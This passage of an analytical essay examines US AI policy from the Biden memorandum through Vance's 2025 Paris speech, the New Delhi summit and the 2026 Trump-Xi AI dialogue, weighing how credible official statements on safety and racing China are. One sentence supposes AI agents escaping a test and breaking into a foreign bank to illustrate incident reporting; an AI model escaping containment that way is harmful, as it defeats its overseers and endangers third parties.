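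Sullivan presented the memorandum to future military and intelligence leaders at the National Defense University. He told them that the United States must outpace its rivals, including China, in using AI, according to DW's *White House orders US security agencies to step up AI use* (2024). He also warned that China was building digital infrastructure that could enable mass surveillance and leave other countries open to coercion, as quoted in Reuters' *US concerned about China's use of AI*. When a reporter at one of the administration's last press briefings asked him to name the greatest threat to national security, Sullivan chose the speed of AI over China or Russia, then added, "We have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules" (Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*).

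This was race rhetoric, though milder than the call for a Manhattan Project that the Commission made a few weeks after the memorandum. It also continued a policy of staying ahead that predated the administration's signing of safety statements. Sullivan said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that he took office in 2021 on the premise that China was determined to surpass the United States. Biden's staff then spent two years preparing chip controls because they thought America's lead in AI was at stake, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

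Both policies also appear in the same document, Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. Two days later in London, Harris described it as a directive to promote safe AI. In the same order, Biden called for the memorandum, so by the time Harris spoke, the White House had told its staff to prepare a plan for keeping an edge over rivals. She did not mention the plan in her speech, though the order was public.

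### "Nothing else matters"

The most damaging evidence against the administration comes from a column that Axios published on January 18, 2025, two days before Trump's inauguration. Its reporters wrote that, whatever Biden's senior team said in public, every background conversation they had with it "came back to China". They paraphrased the officials as saying that "nothing else matters". According to the column, the officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but they intended every move to stop China from getting ahead.

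The wording is the reporters' own, and "basically" marks it as a paraphrase. If it was literally true, the safety statements were a pretense, but the reporters quoted no official and did not say how many conversations they had or when. "On background" usually means that journalists may use what they hear without naming the speaker, so nobody can ask the speaker for clarification.

The claim has become more damning as others have repeated it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage in a footnote and attributes it to Sullivan. Anyone who reads the footnote will think the national security adviser admitted that only China mattered.

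Sullivan's on-the-record comments in the same column were rather different. He warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if the country handled AI badly, said he was not "an AI doomer", and insisted on managing the risks. The column also reports his view that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, much as governments had done with nuclear weapons. An official who cared only about beating China would have had little reason to give his successors that advice.

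People also aren't always franker in private. An official who briefs reporters on background still has an audience in mind, and in Farrell and Gibbons's model a speaker may be more honest in public than in private. Biden's team also had a motive for sounding tough in January 2025. Marc Andreessen, an investor helping with Trump's transition, had called his discussions with the administration "absolutely horrifying" and feared that the administration might strangle AI startups.

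The column is decent evidence that several senior officials put China at the center of AI policy when they talked to these reporters, and the memorandum and the history of the chip controls support that claim. The column is poor evidence that they thought safety was worthless. It also doesn't show that they kept their focus on China secret, because Sullivan often said openly that America had to stay ahead.

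Other critics accused the administration of the opposite fault. Pirate Wires complained in *Biden's AI Policy Team* that "Safety always came first" and that policies to secure the American lead came slowly. The two accusations can't both be right, at least in their strong forms.

### One policy, with an order of priority

Harris and Sullivan, like Commerce Secretary Raimondo, argued that leadership and safety support each other. Harris rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Sullivan made the more strategic argument that a country that is ahead is better placed to shape the rules. He also argued that intense competition makes talks with China more necessary, because terrorists could use AI against both countries and military AI could start a conflict by accident. He thought it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without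 talks.

The Biden administration agreed to research, testing, a network of institutes, talks, and human control of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments required the United States to give up its lead in AI, so officials who said they wanted to keep that lead were not contradicting themselves.

Administration officials were also open with China, the government most likely to object. In Lima, Biden repeated to Xi his reasons for restricting advanced chips on the same day they agreed on nuclear weapons, and Sullivan told reporters about both in one briefing. An administration trying to lull China with talk of safety would have said less about the chips.

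Sullivan spoke for both the safety and China policies, and a National Security Council official led the safety talks in Geneva. The record therefore gives less support to the explanation that the White House assigned safety abroad to some officials and China at home to others. Harris did concentrate on safety, however, and Raimondo mostly did too.

Safety and the American lead in AI were both real aims of one policy, but the administration pursued safety only as long as it did not threaten the lead. A safety agreement in Geneva might have required concessions on chips, and the administration had ruled out concessions in advance. It had good reasons to doubt that such a deal would work, but it also never offered to slow American development in return for anything.

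Some evidence suggests that the administration meant the modest promises it did make. It required American developers to hand over their test results, and its approach to AI alarmed investors such as Andreessen, who went on to help its opponents. If it had wanted safety only as a talking point for summits, it could have avoided imposing that requirement and alarming those investors.

It is unclear whether the Biden administration would have held back an American model that failed a test. The thresholds promised in Seoul might have forced it to decide, since officials would have had to say what should happen to a model that crossed one. The thresholds were due before the Paris summit, which opened three weeks after Biden left office.

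## Paris 2025: Vance's speech and the refusal to sign

On February 11, 2025, three weeks into Donald Trump's second term, Vice President JD Vance told governments at the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement.

Biden's officials had talked about staying ahead of China mostly to American audiences, while Vance spoke about American leadership at the summit itself. The evidence only partly supports the claim that the American messages at home and at summits had converged on racing China.

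### The speech

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, spoke for about fifteen minutes. After thanking his hosts, he said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and made four main points:

1. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the partner other countries preferred.
2. Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
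3. AI must stay free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
4. AI policy would favor workers, whom the technology would make more productive but never replace.

Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and manufactured there. Domestic manufacturing was an ambition, because factories in Taiwan made most of the advanced chips that American companies designed.

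The line about "hand-wringing" comes from a passage on electricity. Vance complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He then said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and argued that power plants and chip factories would win it. He did not say which safety measures he meant.

Vance was also suspicious of companies that asked for rules. He thought the loudest calls for regulation often came from companies that already dominated the market, so politicians should ask whether a safety rule would help the public or the company asking for it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in the audience, according to a Times report copied by Storyfa.

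Vance spent about a minute and a half on authoritarian regimes. He accused some of them of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to "close pathways" to AI capabilities that could threaten everyone. He warned other governments against buying cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

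Near the end of the speech, Vance argued against restraint as directly as any American official had at a summit. He described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty in the right ones. If countries treated AI as too dangerous and chose "to hold ourselves back", he said, they would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

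Other passages were more conciliatory. Vance said that the United States did not want or need to "go it alone" and hoped to "partner with all of you". He invited other countries to copy the American approach if it suited them. He also said that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Partnership, however, required international rules that encouraged AI, and Vance said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. After his concession on safety, he immediately added that "focus matters". But he objected only to excessive regulation, which left the administration free to test models for some dangers.

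### What the word counts show

| Term in the Paris speech | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Regulation and related words, including "overregulation" and "deregulatory" | 11 |
| Safety | 5 |
| Authoritarian | 4 |
| Europe, European or EU | 3, plus one of the EU privacy law GDPR |
| China | 0 |
| Race | 0 |

In his speech, Vance referred to regulation about once every 215 words. Two of his five references to safety were about companies that might ask for safety rules to protect themselves. None of the five was about a specific danger, although the ministers in Seoul, including an American, had singled out two dangers.

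The word counts understate the speech's concern with China. Three of the four uses of "authoritarian" referred to foreign regimes, and listeners would have known that Vance meant Chinese 5G equipment. His talk of the future being "won" also implied a contest. But he was far less direct about China than Ted Cruz was in the Senate three months later.

In her 2023 London speech, Kamala Harris hadn't mentioned China or an AI race either. The larger change was in which dangers American officials discussed. Harris spent much of her speech on possible harms from AI, while Vance mostly discussed harms from regulating it.

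Vance criticized the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and GDPR, which covers personal data. Neither law is mainly about AI. He did not name the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

### The statement that Washington refused

Countries that signed the Paris statement agreed on six priorities. Five appear in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*:

- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
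- innovation without too much concentration in the market
- good effects on work and jobs
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- closer international cooperation on governance.

The sixth was to make AI more accessible and so narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

The signatories promised few specific actions. According to CSIS, they agreed to launch a platform for AI in the public interest, pay more attention to AI's effect on the environment, and set up a network of observatories to study jobs. They set no thresholds for dangerous models. CSIS thought safety had almost disappeared from the summit's official documents, though the statement still included the word "safe".

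More governments signed the declaration after the summit. The first reports gave 60 signatories, and HCAMag later counted 64, including the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Hallam (2025) wrote in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China's signature surprised some observers. According to PYMNTS, Zhang said that China wanted to work with other countries on AI security.

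Signing the declaration would not have slowed any American AI project. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. A government could therefore refuse because it wanted no limits on AI or because it wanted much stronger ones. China signed without promising any restraint, and the United States could have done the same.

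### Why the United States refused

Vance never mentioned the statement in his speech, and the American government did not immediately explain its refusal. The only reason traceable to an American official came from a White House official who spoke anonymously to NPR. In *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, Shivaram (2025) reported that the official thought it would be "inappropriate" to sign before Trump had his own AI action plan.

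That reason is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Diplomats usually negotiate a summit text over several weeks, as Worldcrunch noted, and the administration had been in office for only three. But the White House published its plan in July and could have added its name to the text then, as other governments had done after the summit.

Other reports pointed to the declaration's wording. In a Financial Times account reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who attended the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Times reported that the Americans had tried to remove the language on inclusion, sustainability and international frameworks. Politico also identified "sustainable" and "inclusive" as the problem, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. These reports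 agree fairly well, but they rely on unnamed or foreign sources, and more than one may come from the same person.

Commentators made guesses of their own:

- Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French think tank, thought that "inclusive and sustainable AI" was simply not on the administration's list of priorities.
- John Tasioulas inferred the American motive from Vance's call to focus less on safety, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*.
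- Gizmodo suspected that China's signature was at least part of the problem.

Gizmodo's guess is the only one of the three that makes China central, and none of the sourced reasons involved racing China. The guess is weak because the United States had signed alongside China at Bletchley, and the Trump administration did the same in New Delhi a year after Paris.

### Britain's different reasons

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government agreed with much of the statement but complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it had no general objection to joint texts or environmental language.

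A spokesman for the prime minister said, "This isn't about the US". In another report, the prime minister's office said it was not aware of the American reasons. In March a British minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that Britain had worked hard to agree a text but had failed on some parts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

British officials never made clear which parts of the declaration they objected to. When Baroness Kramer asked in a House of Lords debate on April 29 which words the government had wanted to remove, the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details. In a later letter to a different peer, the minister for gambling and heritage repeated the February explanation almost word for word (Twycross, 2025).

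That explanation is open to doubt. Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it didn't go far enough on security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas thought Britain was partly aligning itself with Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

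Britain, which had hosted the first safety summit and was not claiming to race China for first place in AI, also refused to sign the Paris text. A government could therefore reject the text without wanting to win an AI race, so the missing American signature alone does not establish a racing motive.

### Who went to Paris

The composition of the delegation is better evidence of American priorities. Four days before Vance spoke, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had canceled plans to send people from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including representatives of the American AI Safety Institute. Two people close to the plans and a third briefed on them told Reuters that the institute's technical staff would not attend. The institute did not immediately comment.

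Vance took Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House science policy office. Both worked on technology policy, so the delegation had expertise on AI, but it did not include the people who tested advanced models and had helped run the meeting of safety institutes in San Francisco three months earlier.

The new administration may have preferred to send its own appointees, and it also canceled trips by officials outside the institute. But sending a few testers would have cost little and would have supported Vance's assurance that safety still mattered.

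### Supporters and critics

Vance's supporters argued that too much caution also does harm. In R Street Institute's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, the analyst Adam Thierer called earlier summits "pessimistic and foreboding" and said Europe's rules had held back investment and growth in its AI industry. He favored "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new technologies without first asking the government. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a shift away from treating AI as inherently a safety problem.

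These supporters could point to promises to cut red tape that President Emmanuel Macron of France and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, both made in Paris. Vance's point about large companies is also serious, since rules can burden startups more. And a government that does not intend to follow a statement is more honest if it refuses to sign.

Critics thought Vance had confused bad rules with necessary ones. Gregory Allen of CSIS told NPR that overregulation was a reasonable worry, but that "throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety could give China an opportunity to lead. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, feared that the United States would lose the benefits of cooperation. Macron argued that people might reject AI as unreliable unless rules gave them reason to trust it.

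Vance also did not answer the main case for caution. The first International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced with more than a hundred contributors, had come out a week before the summit. Vance put content moderation, privacy and safety into one argument against excessive regulation, although an official could have disliked Europe's rules on online speech and still accepted tests for dangerous capabilities.

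Much of this dispute is between people discussing different rules. Thierer could be right that Europe's laws had discouraged investment even if Allen is right that advanced models need safety checks. An observer can't tell from Vance's speech how the administration would treat a cheap, narrow test for a severe danger.

### The same message at home

Vance's Paris speech can fairly be compared with Trump's January executive order on AI and Vance's next major AI speech, in Washington, because all three came from the same administration within eight weeks. Vance gave the Washington speech, published as *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), on March 18 at an event hosted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

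| Subject | Order, January 23 | Paris, February 11 | Washington, March 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | "Global AI dominance" | American AI as the "gold standard" | American AI systems dominant worldwide |
| Regulation | Revoked Biden policies that it called barriers to innovation | Excessive regulation could kill the industry | A promise to "slash regulations" |
| Workers | No specific policy | AI will supplement workers, who get a "seat at the table" | AI should enhance the value of labor |
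| Energy | No specific policy | More reliable power for AI | Cheaper energy for industry |
| Rivals | No country named | "Authoritarian regimes" | "Other nations" that caught up with American industry |

The Paris speech closely matched the order. Both called for AI free from ideological bias. Vance openly presented domestic policy to a foreign audience, citing the order when he promised an action plan without an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

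In Washington he repeated much of the Paris message to a friendlier audience. "We shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence," he said, according to Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). He compared AI to the cash machine, which he thought had been good for bank tellers overall. A reporter's notes at The American Presidency Project (2025) record him promising lower taxes, fewer regulations and cheaper energy so that companies could "build, build, build".

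Vance's emphasis changed in Washington, where he spent much of his time on factories and wages. He called cheap labor "a drug that too many American firms got addicted to", as Devlin (2025) quotes him in *Vance*. He also argued that Americans had wrongly assumed other countries would always do the less advanced work. Fox News quoted him saying, "We were squeezed from both ends." His message about economic rivalry was aimed at American employers as well as foreign competitors.

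The claim of convergence is partly correct. The administration said much the same thing in Washington and in Paris about American leadership, regulation and workers. It did not offer foreign audiences reassurances about safety that it withheld at home.

### Racing China or opposing rules

Some supporters heard a message about China in the Paris speech. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, identified the European Union, large technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party as the speech's targets. Thierer hoped that Europe would "race alongside us". The timing also encouraged this reading, because DeepSeek's new model had sent Nvidia's shares down 17 percent the month before.

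Vance's promises to protect America's advantage and keep AI capabilities from adversaries continued an existing policy of staying ahead. Biden's officials had restricted chip exports for the same purpose while also signing safety statements. The Trump administration departed from their approach in Paris by openly opposing the rules and cautious language that had accompanied the policy.

Von der Leyen and Vance were both enthusiastic about the AI race, so that enthusiasm was not the main dividing line in Paris. CSIS reported that von der Leyen told the summit that global leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced plans to raise €200 billion for AI. France had secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Macron offered French nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", mocking Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

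Vance and von der Leyen differed more about regulation. She wanted to simplify European rules, while he wanted Europe to stop applying many of them to American companies. She spoke directly after him, and he left without hearing her.

The American messages seem to have converged mainly on opposing regulation, particularly foreign regulation of American companies. Racing China was a second theme that Vance left mostly implicit, and he could have given most of the Paris speech even if China had no AI industry. The two themes do support each other, since anyone who believes the country must stay ahead has an extra reason to dislike rules that might slow it down.

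### More believable and less reassuring

A government is usually easier to believe when it tells foreigners what they don't want to hear than when it flatters them. Vance could have signed a nonbinding statement and gained some goodwill without changing anything at home. Instead, the administration annoyed its hosts and repeated its position in Washington five weeks later. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called the speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration, and probably few listeners left expecting Washington to accept strict international rules.

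The earlier example of Bayes' rule shows roughly how much this evidence might count. Suppose, using invented figures, that an administration willing to accept restraint had a 20 percent chance of giving this speech and refusing to sign the statement, and an unwilling one had a 60 percent chance. An observer who began with a probability of 0.5 that Washington would accept restraint would lower it to 0.25, a much larger change than the one the safety statement produced in the earlier example.

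However, the first figure may be too low. Trump's supporters disliked European regulation and official language about inclusion, so even an administration open to some limits on AI had reasons to attack the regulation and reject the language. If a willing administration would have acted this way 50 percent of the time, the observer's estimate would fall only to 0.45. Vance's plain speaking abroad is weaker evidence because it was also popular with his own voters and carried little political risk at home.

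Some parts of Vance's speech were also more credible than others. His opposition to new rules was consistent with the order and with what he told investors in March. His assurance that safety still mattered was much less credible, because he named no safety measure the administration would support and the institute's testers had stayed at home. After Paris, a foreign government could reasonably expect the United States to oppose broad AI regulation, but it could not tell whether Washington would refuse a narrow agreement with Beijing, such as the one on human control of nuclear weapons, because Vance did not discuss any.

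## New Delhi and the Trump-Xi meetings: rejecting global rules while making limited agreements

Seven months after the Paris summit, the administration offered to help enforce one global agreement while rejecting others. On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the worldwide ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

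The ban on biological weapons needs enforcing. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspectors, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support. Trump did not explain who would run the AI system he proposed or how it would tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant, which can use much of the same equipment.

Trump's and Kratsios's positions were consistent because Trump wanted to use AI to enforce limits on weapons, while Kratsios opposed limits on AI. Trump's proposal would not have restrained any AI developer. He could have shown commitment by offering to let the system check American laboratories first, but he did not.

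### The American speech in New Delhi

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told delegates in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that too many international forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear" and named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had set up the previous August, as one of them. He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", but suspected it was mostly cosmetic.

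Kratsios worried that the world would abandon AI out of fear, as he thought it had abandoned nuclear power for decades. That comparison can also support stricter rules, because public support for nuclear power fell after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. An industry that depends on public acceptance therefore has reason to worry about accidents as well as regulation.

He also argued that focusing on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny easier. These are reasonable objections to a powerful world regulator, but nobody in New Delhi was proposing one. They are much weaker objections to governments testing models at home and comparing results.

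Kratsios did support national rules for particular uses and industries. He said that people would not trust AI without policies to safeguard their interests, and that governance "must be local". A government with that view could still stop one of its own companies from releasing a dangerous model, although Kratsios did not suggest this.

Kratsios used race rhetoric more openly than Vance had in Paris. He told foreign delegates that the American action plan was "a strategy for winning the AI race", much as he had described it in Washington. He did not name China, but he said that when "competitor nations" claimed breakthroughs, American companies recognized "tell-tale signs of American innovation", a fairly plain accusation of copying.

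Kratsios spent much of the speech selling American AI to other governments. He said that more than three quarters of the billion people who used leading American AI platforms lived outside the United States. He told governments that real sovereignty meant adopting the best available technology now, instead of trying to build everything themselves. He said they could own data centers that American companies built: "They build it; it's yours." A buyer would still rely on the US government to license the chips, and Kratsios did not discuss what would happen if a later administration refused.

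The offers were fairly concrete. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists them:

- a program to include other countries' leading AI companies in American export packages
- a new World Bank fund and several American lending programs for buyers
- volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps to help put AI into public services
- work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on secure standards for AI agents.

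Only the last item had much to do with safety. The center was formerly the AI Safety Institute, and in New Delhi the United States presented the center's work as part of an export plan.

The same document names Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as a member of the delegation. Helberg had been one of the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation for a race to AGI. His role representing the United States at the 2026 summit makes it a little harder to dismiss the recommendation as the work of people without power, but it does not make the recommendation policy. Helberg also did not need to change his mind to join the delegation, because nothing in the New Delhi declaration would have slowed a race to AGI.

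### Why Washington could sign this time

Kratsios advised other countries not to join "purely symbolic" international efforts. That same week, the United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no binding steps.

Like the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration addresses wider access to AI, jobs and efficient use of energy. It differs mostly on governance and safety. The Americans had reportedly disliked the language about multilateralism in Paris. The New Delhi text pairs cooperation with respect for national sovereignty, the main theme of Kratsios's speech. It also favors voluntary measures led by industry and calls for AI that is secure, trustworthy and robust, whereas the Paris text also called for AI to be "safe".

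The administration also could no longer say, as one official had about Paris, that it was too early to sign because Trump did not yet have an action plan. India was a large potential customer for American AI, and Kratsios reminded his hosts that the Biden administration's rules on AI exports had put India in a "supposed second tier" and that Trump had repealed them. The administration had good commercial reasons not to snub India over a text that required very little.

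The United States issued a separate joint statement with India that favored entrepreneurship and innovation. The administration could put its preferred policy into that statement and treat the summit declaration as a courtesy.

All of these reasons probably played some part. An administration that wanted no limits at all could have signed for any of them, so the signature is very weak evidence that the administration had become more willing to accept limits.

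### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Four days after the visit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges and agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had informally confirmed it.

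The two governments described the purpose of the AI talks differently. Guo wanted the countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance for the good of humanity. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Bessent giving a much narrower aim, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and calling the talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements.

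Bessent's aim was a natural place to start because terrorists and criminals threaten both countries. It would not obviously require either government to limit its own use of AI. But it could become contentious, because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot keep it from non-state actors, and several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models, export controls and China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue had to settle.

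Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July. China did not confirm that schedule, and the next round of agreements came in September.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments had discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent used the consultations to work on a channel for AI emergencies, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

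In public, Trump was still talking about winning. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he had told reporters in Ireland earlier that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On the day of the summit's main meeting, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as opposition to new guardrails, which fits his other statements much better than a call to freeze AI development would. Xi told the summit that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

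The next day they announced an agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the summaries each government published, and their wording is similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated it together.

| Subject | White House summary | Chinese State Council summary |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
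| What the talks are for | Views on risks and benefits related to SI | Views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a term for systems that outdo people at everything. The White House reported that both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's own summary did not include it. The term itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about other agreements that only American officials have described.

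Both governments referred to a "next" exchange, so they apparently counted an earlier conversation as the first. That conversation was probably the September consultations, which would mean the dialogue began as part of trade talks.

Neither summary defines "incident," and Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, for example, reporting it through the channel would embarrass the company and reveal weaknesses in American security to Beijing. But if Washington stayed silent and Beijing traced the attack to the United States, Chinese officials might conclude that it was deliberate. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack by another. She recommended a communication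 mechanism for AI incidents, which the governments agreed to four months later.

A government would therefore have some reason to report an accident that the other side is likely to notice, but much less reason to report one that stayed inside a laboratory, even though both countries could learn from such a near miss.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to a one-page account from the Chinese Foreign Ministry. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the account as light on details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the attention to working-level contacts could make relations more durable. That is plausible, because officials who meet regularly can keep talking when their leaders are angry with each other.

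### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, nine days before the third meeting, Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences.

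In July 2025, Kratsios mocked the Biden administration's limits around testing models before release. Sixteen months later, the Treasury secretary wanted to compare testing methods with China. The two positions are compatible, because governments can compare tests without making them mandatory. Still, the administration had come to treat testing before release as an ordinary part of dealing with AI, and it was willing to say so to an American audience.

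The direct channel does not seem to have been working yet more than six weeks after both governments announced it. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported Bessent saying that the countries were still establishing the dialogue. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the text the Treasury released, describes the dialogue as already under way but lists the direct channel among the things Bessent expected.

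#### What Trump rejected

Trump spoke to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen on November 19, hours before he met Xi. He said that AI was "almost completely good" but that people had to be very careful managing its "bad elements". He then said that the United States would not allow anyone to control or stifle AI.

News organizations disagree on an important point, whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on notes that reporters traveling with the president shared with other media, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) use the Turkish and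 Spanish for "globalist regulation". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) is closer to the "globalist" version.

Trump probably said "globalist". He often uses the word, it sounds somewhat like "robust" in a noisy room, and two news agencies working in different languages are unlikely to have invented it. If he said "globalist", he was repeating what Kratsios had said in New Delhi, and he did not rule out American rules. If he said "robust", he was also rejecting strong regulation at home. The rest of the sentence, which refers to anything that would "control and stifle" AI, could apply to either.

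#### What the two leaders discussed

The leaders cannot have spent long on AI, because the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farm exports (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

There are three accounts of what they said about it.

China's account is the most general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and repeated that the technology must always remain under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua presented closer coordination on AI risks as something Xi wanted, not as an agreement.

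Trump went slightly further in an interview with NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him saying that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its headline makes this sound firmer than Trump did, since he described a shared view that some guardrails would be good but no agreement on a specific one.

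Bessent gave the most specific account, on CNBC the day after the meeting. He said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He considered this one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua's report on the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

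Bessent described the military agreement in three ways during the interview, and they do not mean the same thing:

1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
2. AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
3. Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. Under the third, a general could order an attack and let AI choose every target, because a human had been involved in launching it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the standard Biden and Xi set for nuclear weapons in Lima. For example, an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

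If Bessent was right, Trump and Xi went beyond the Lima agreement by covering conventional weapons. That would be an important step, and a surprisingly quick one given how long Sullivan says the much narrower Lima statement took. Most likely, Xi said something general about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent later described it as a military commitment. Xi had used the phrase "under human control" in public at both of the last two meetings, so the Americans could easily have taken it as agreement. It is also possible that the leaders did discuss weapons and China chose not to publicize it.

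Trump opposed regulation and supported guardrails on the same day. On a sympathetic reading, the two positions are compatible, because regulation usually means rules for companies, while the guardrails were something two governments might agree on. But Trump did not define "guardrails", so supporting them did not commit him to anything that would conflict with his speech.

#### The missing November session

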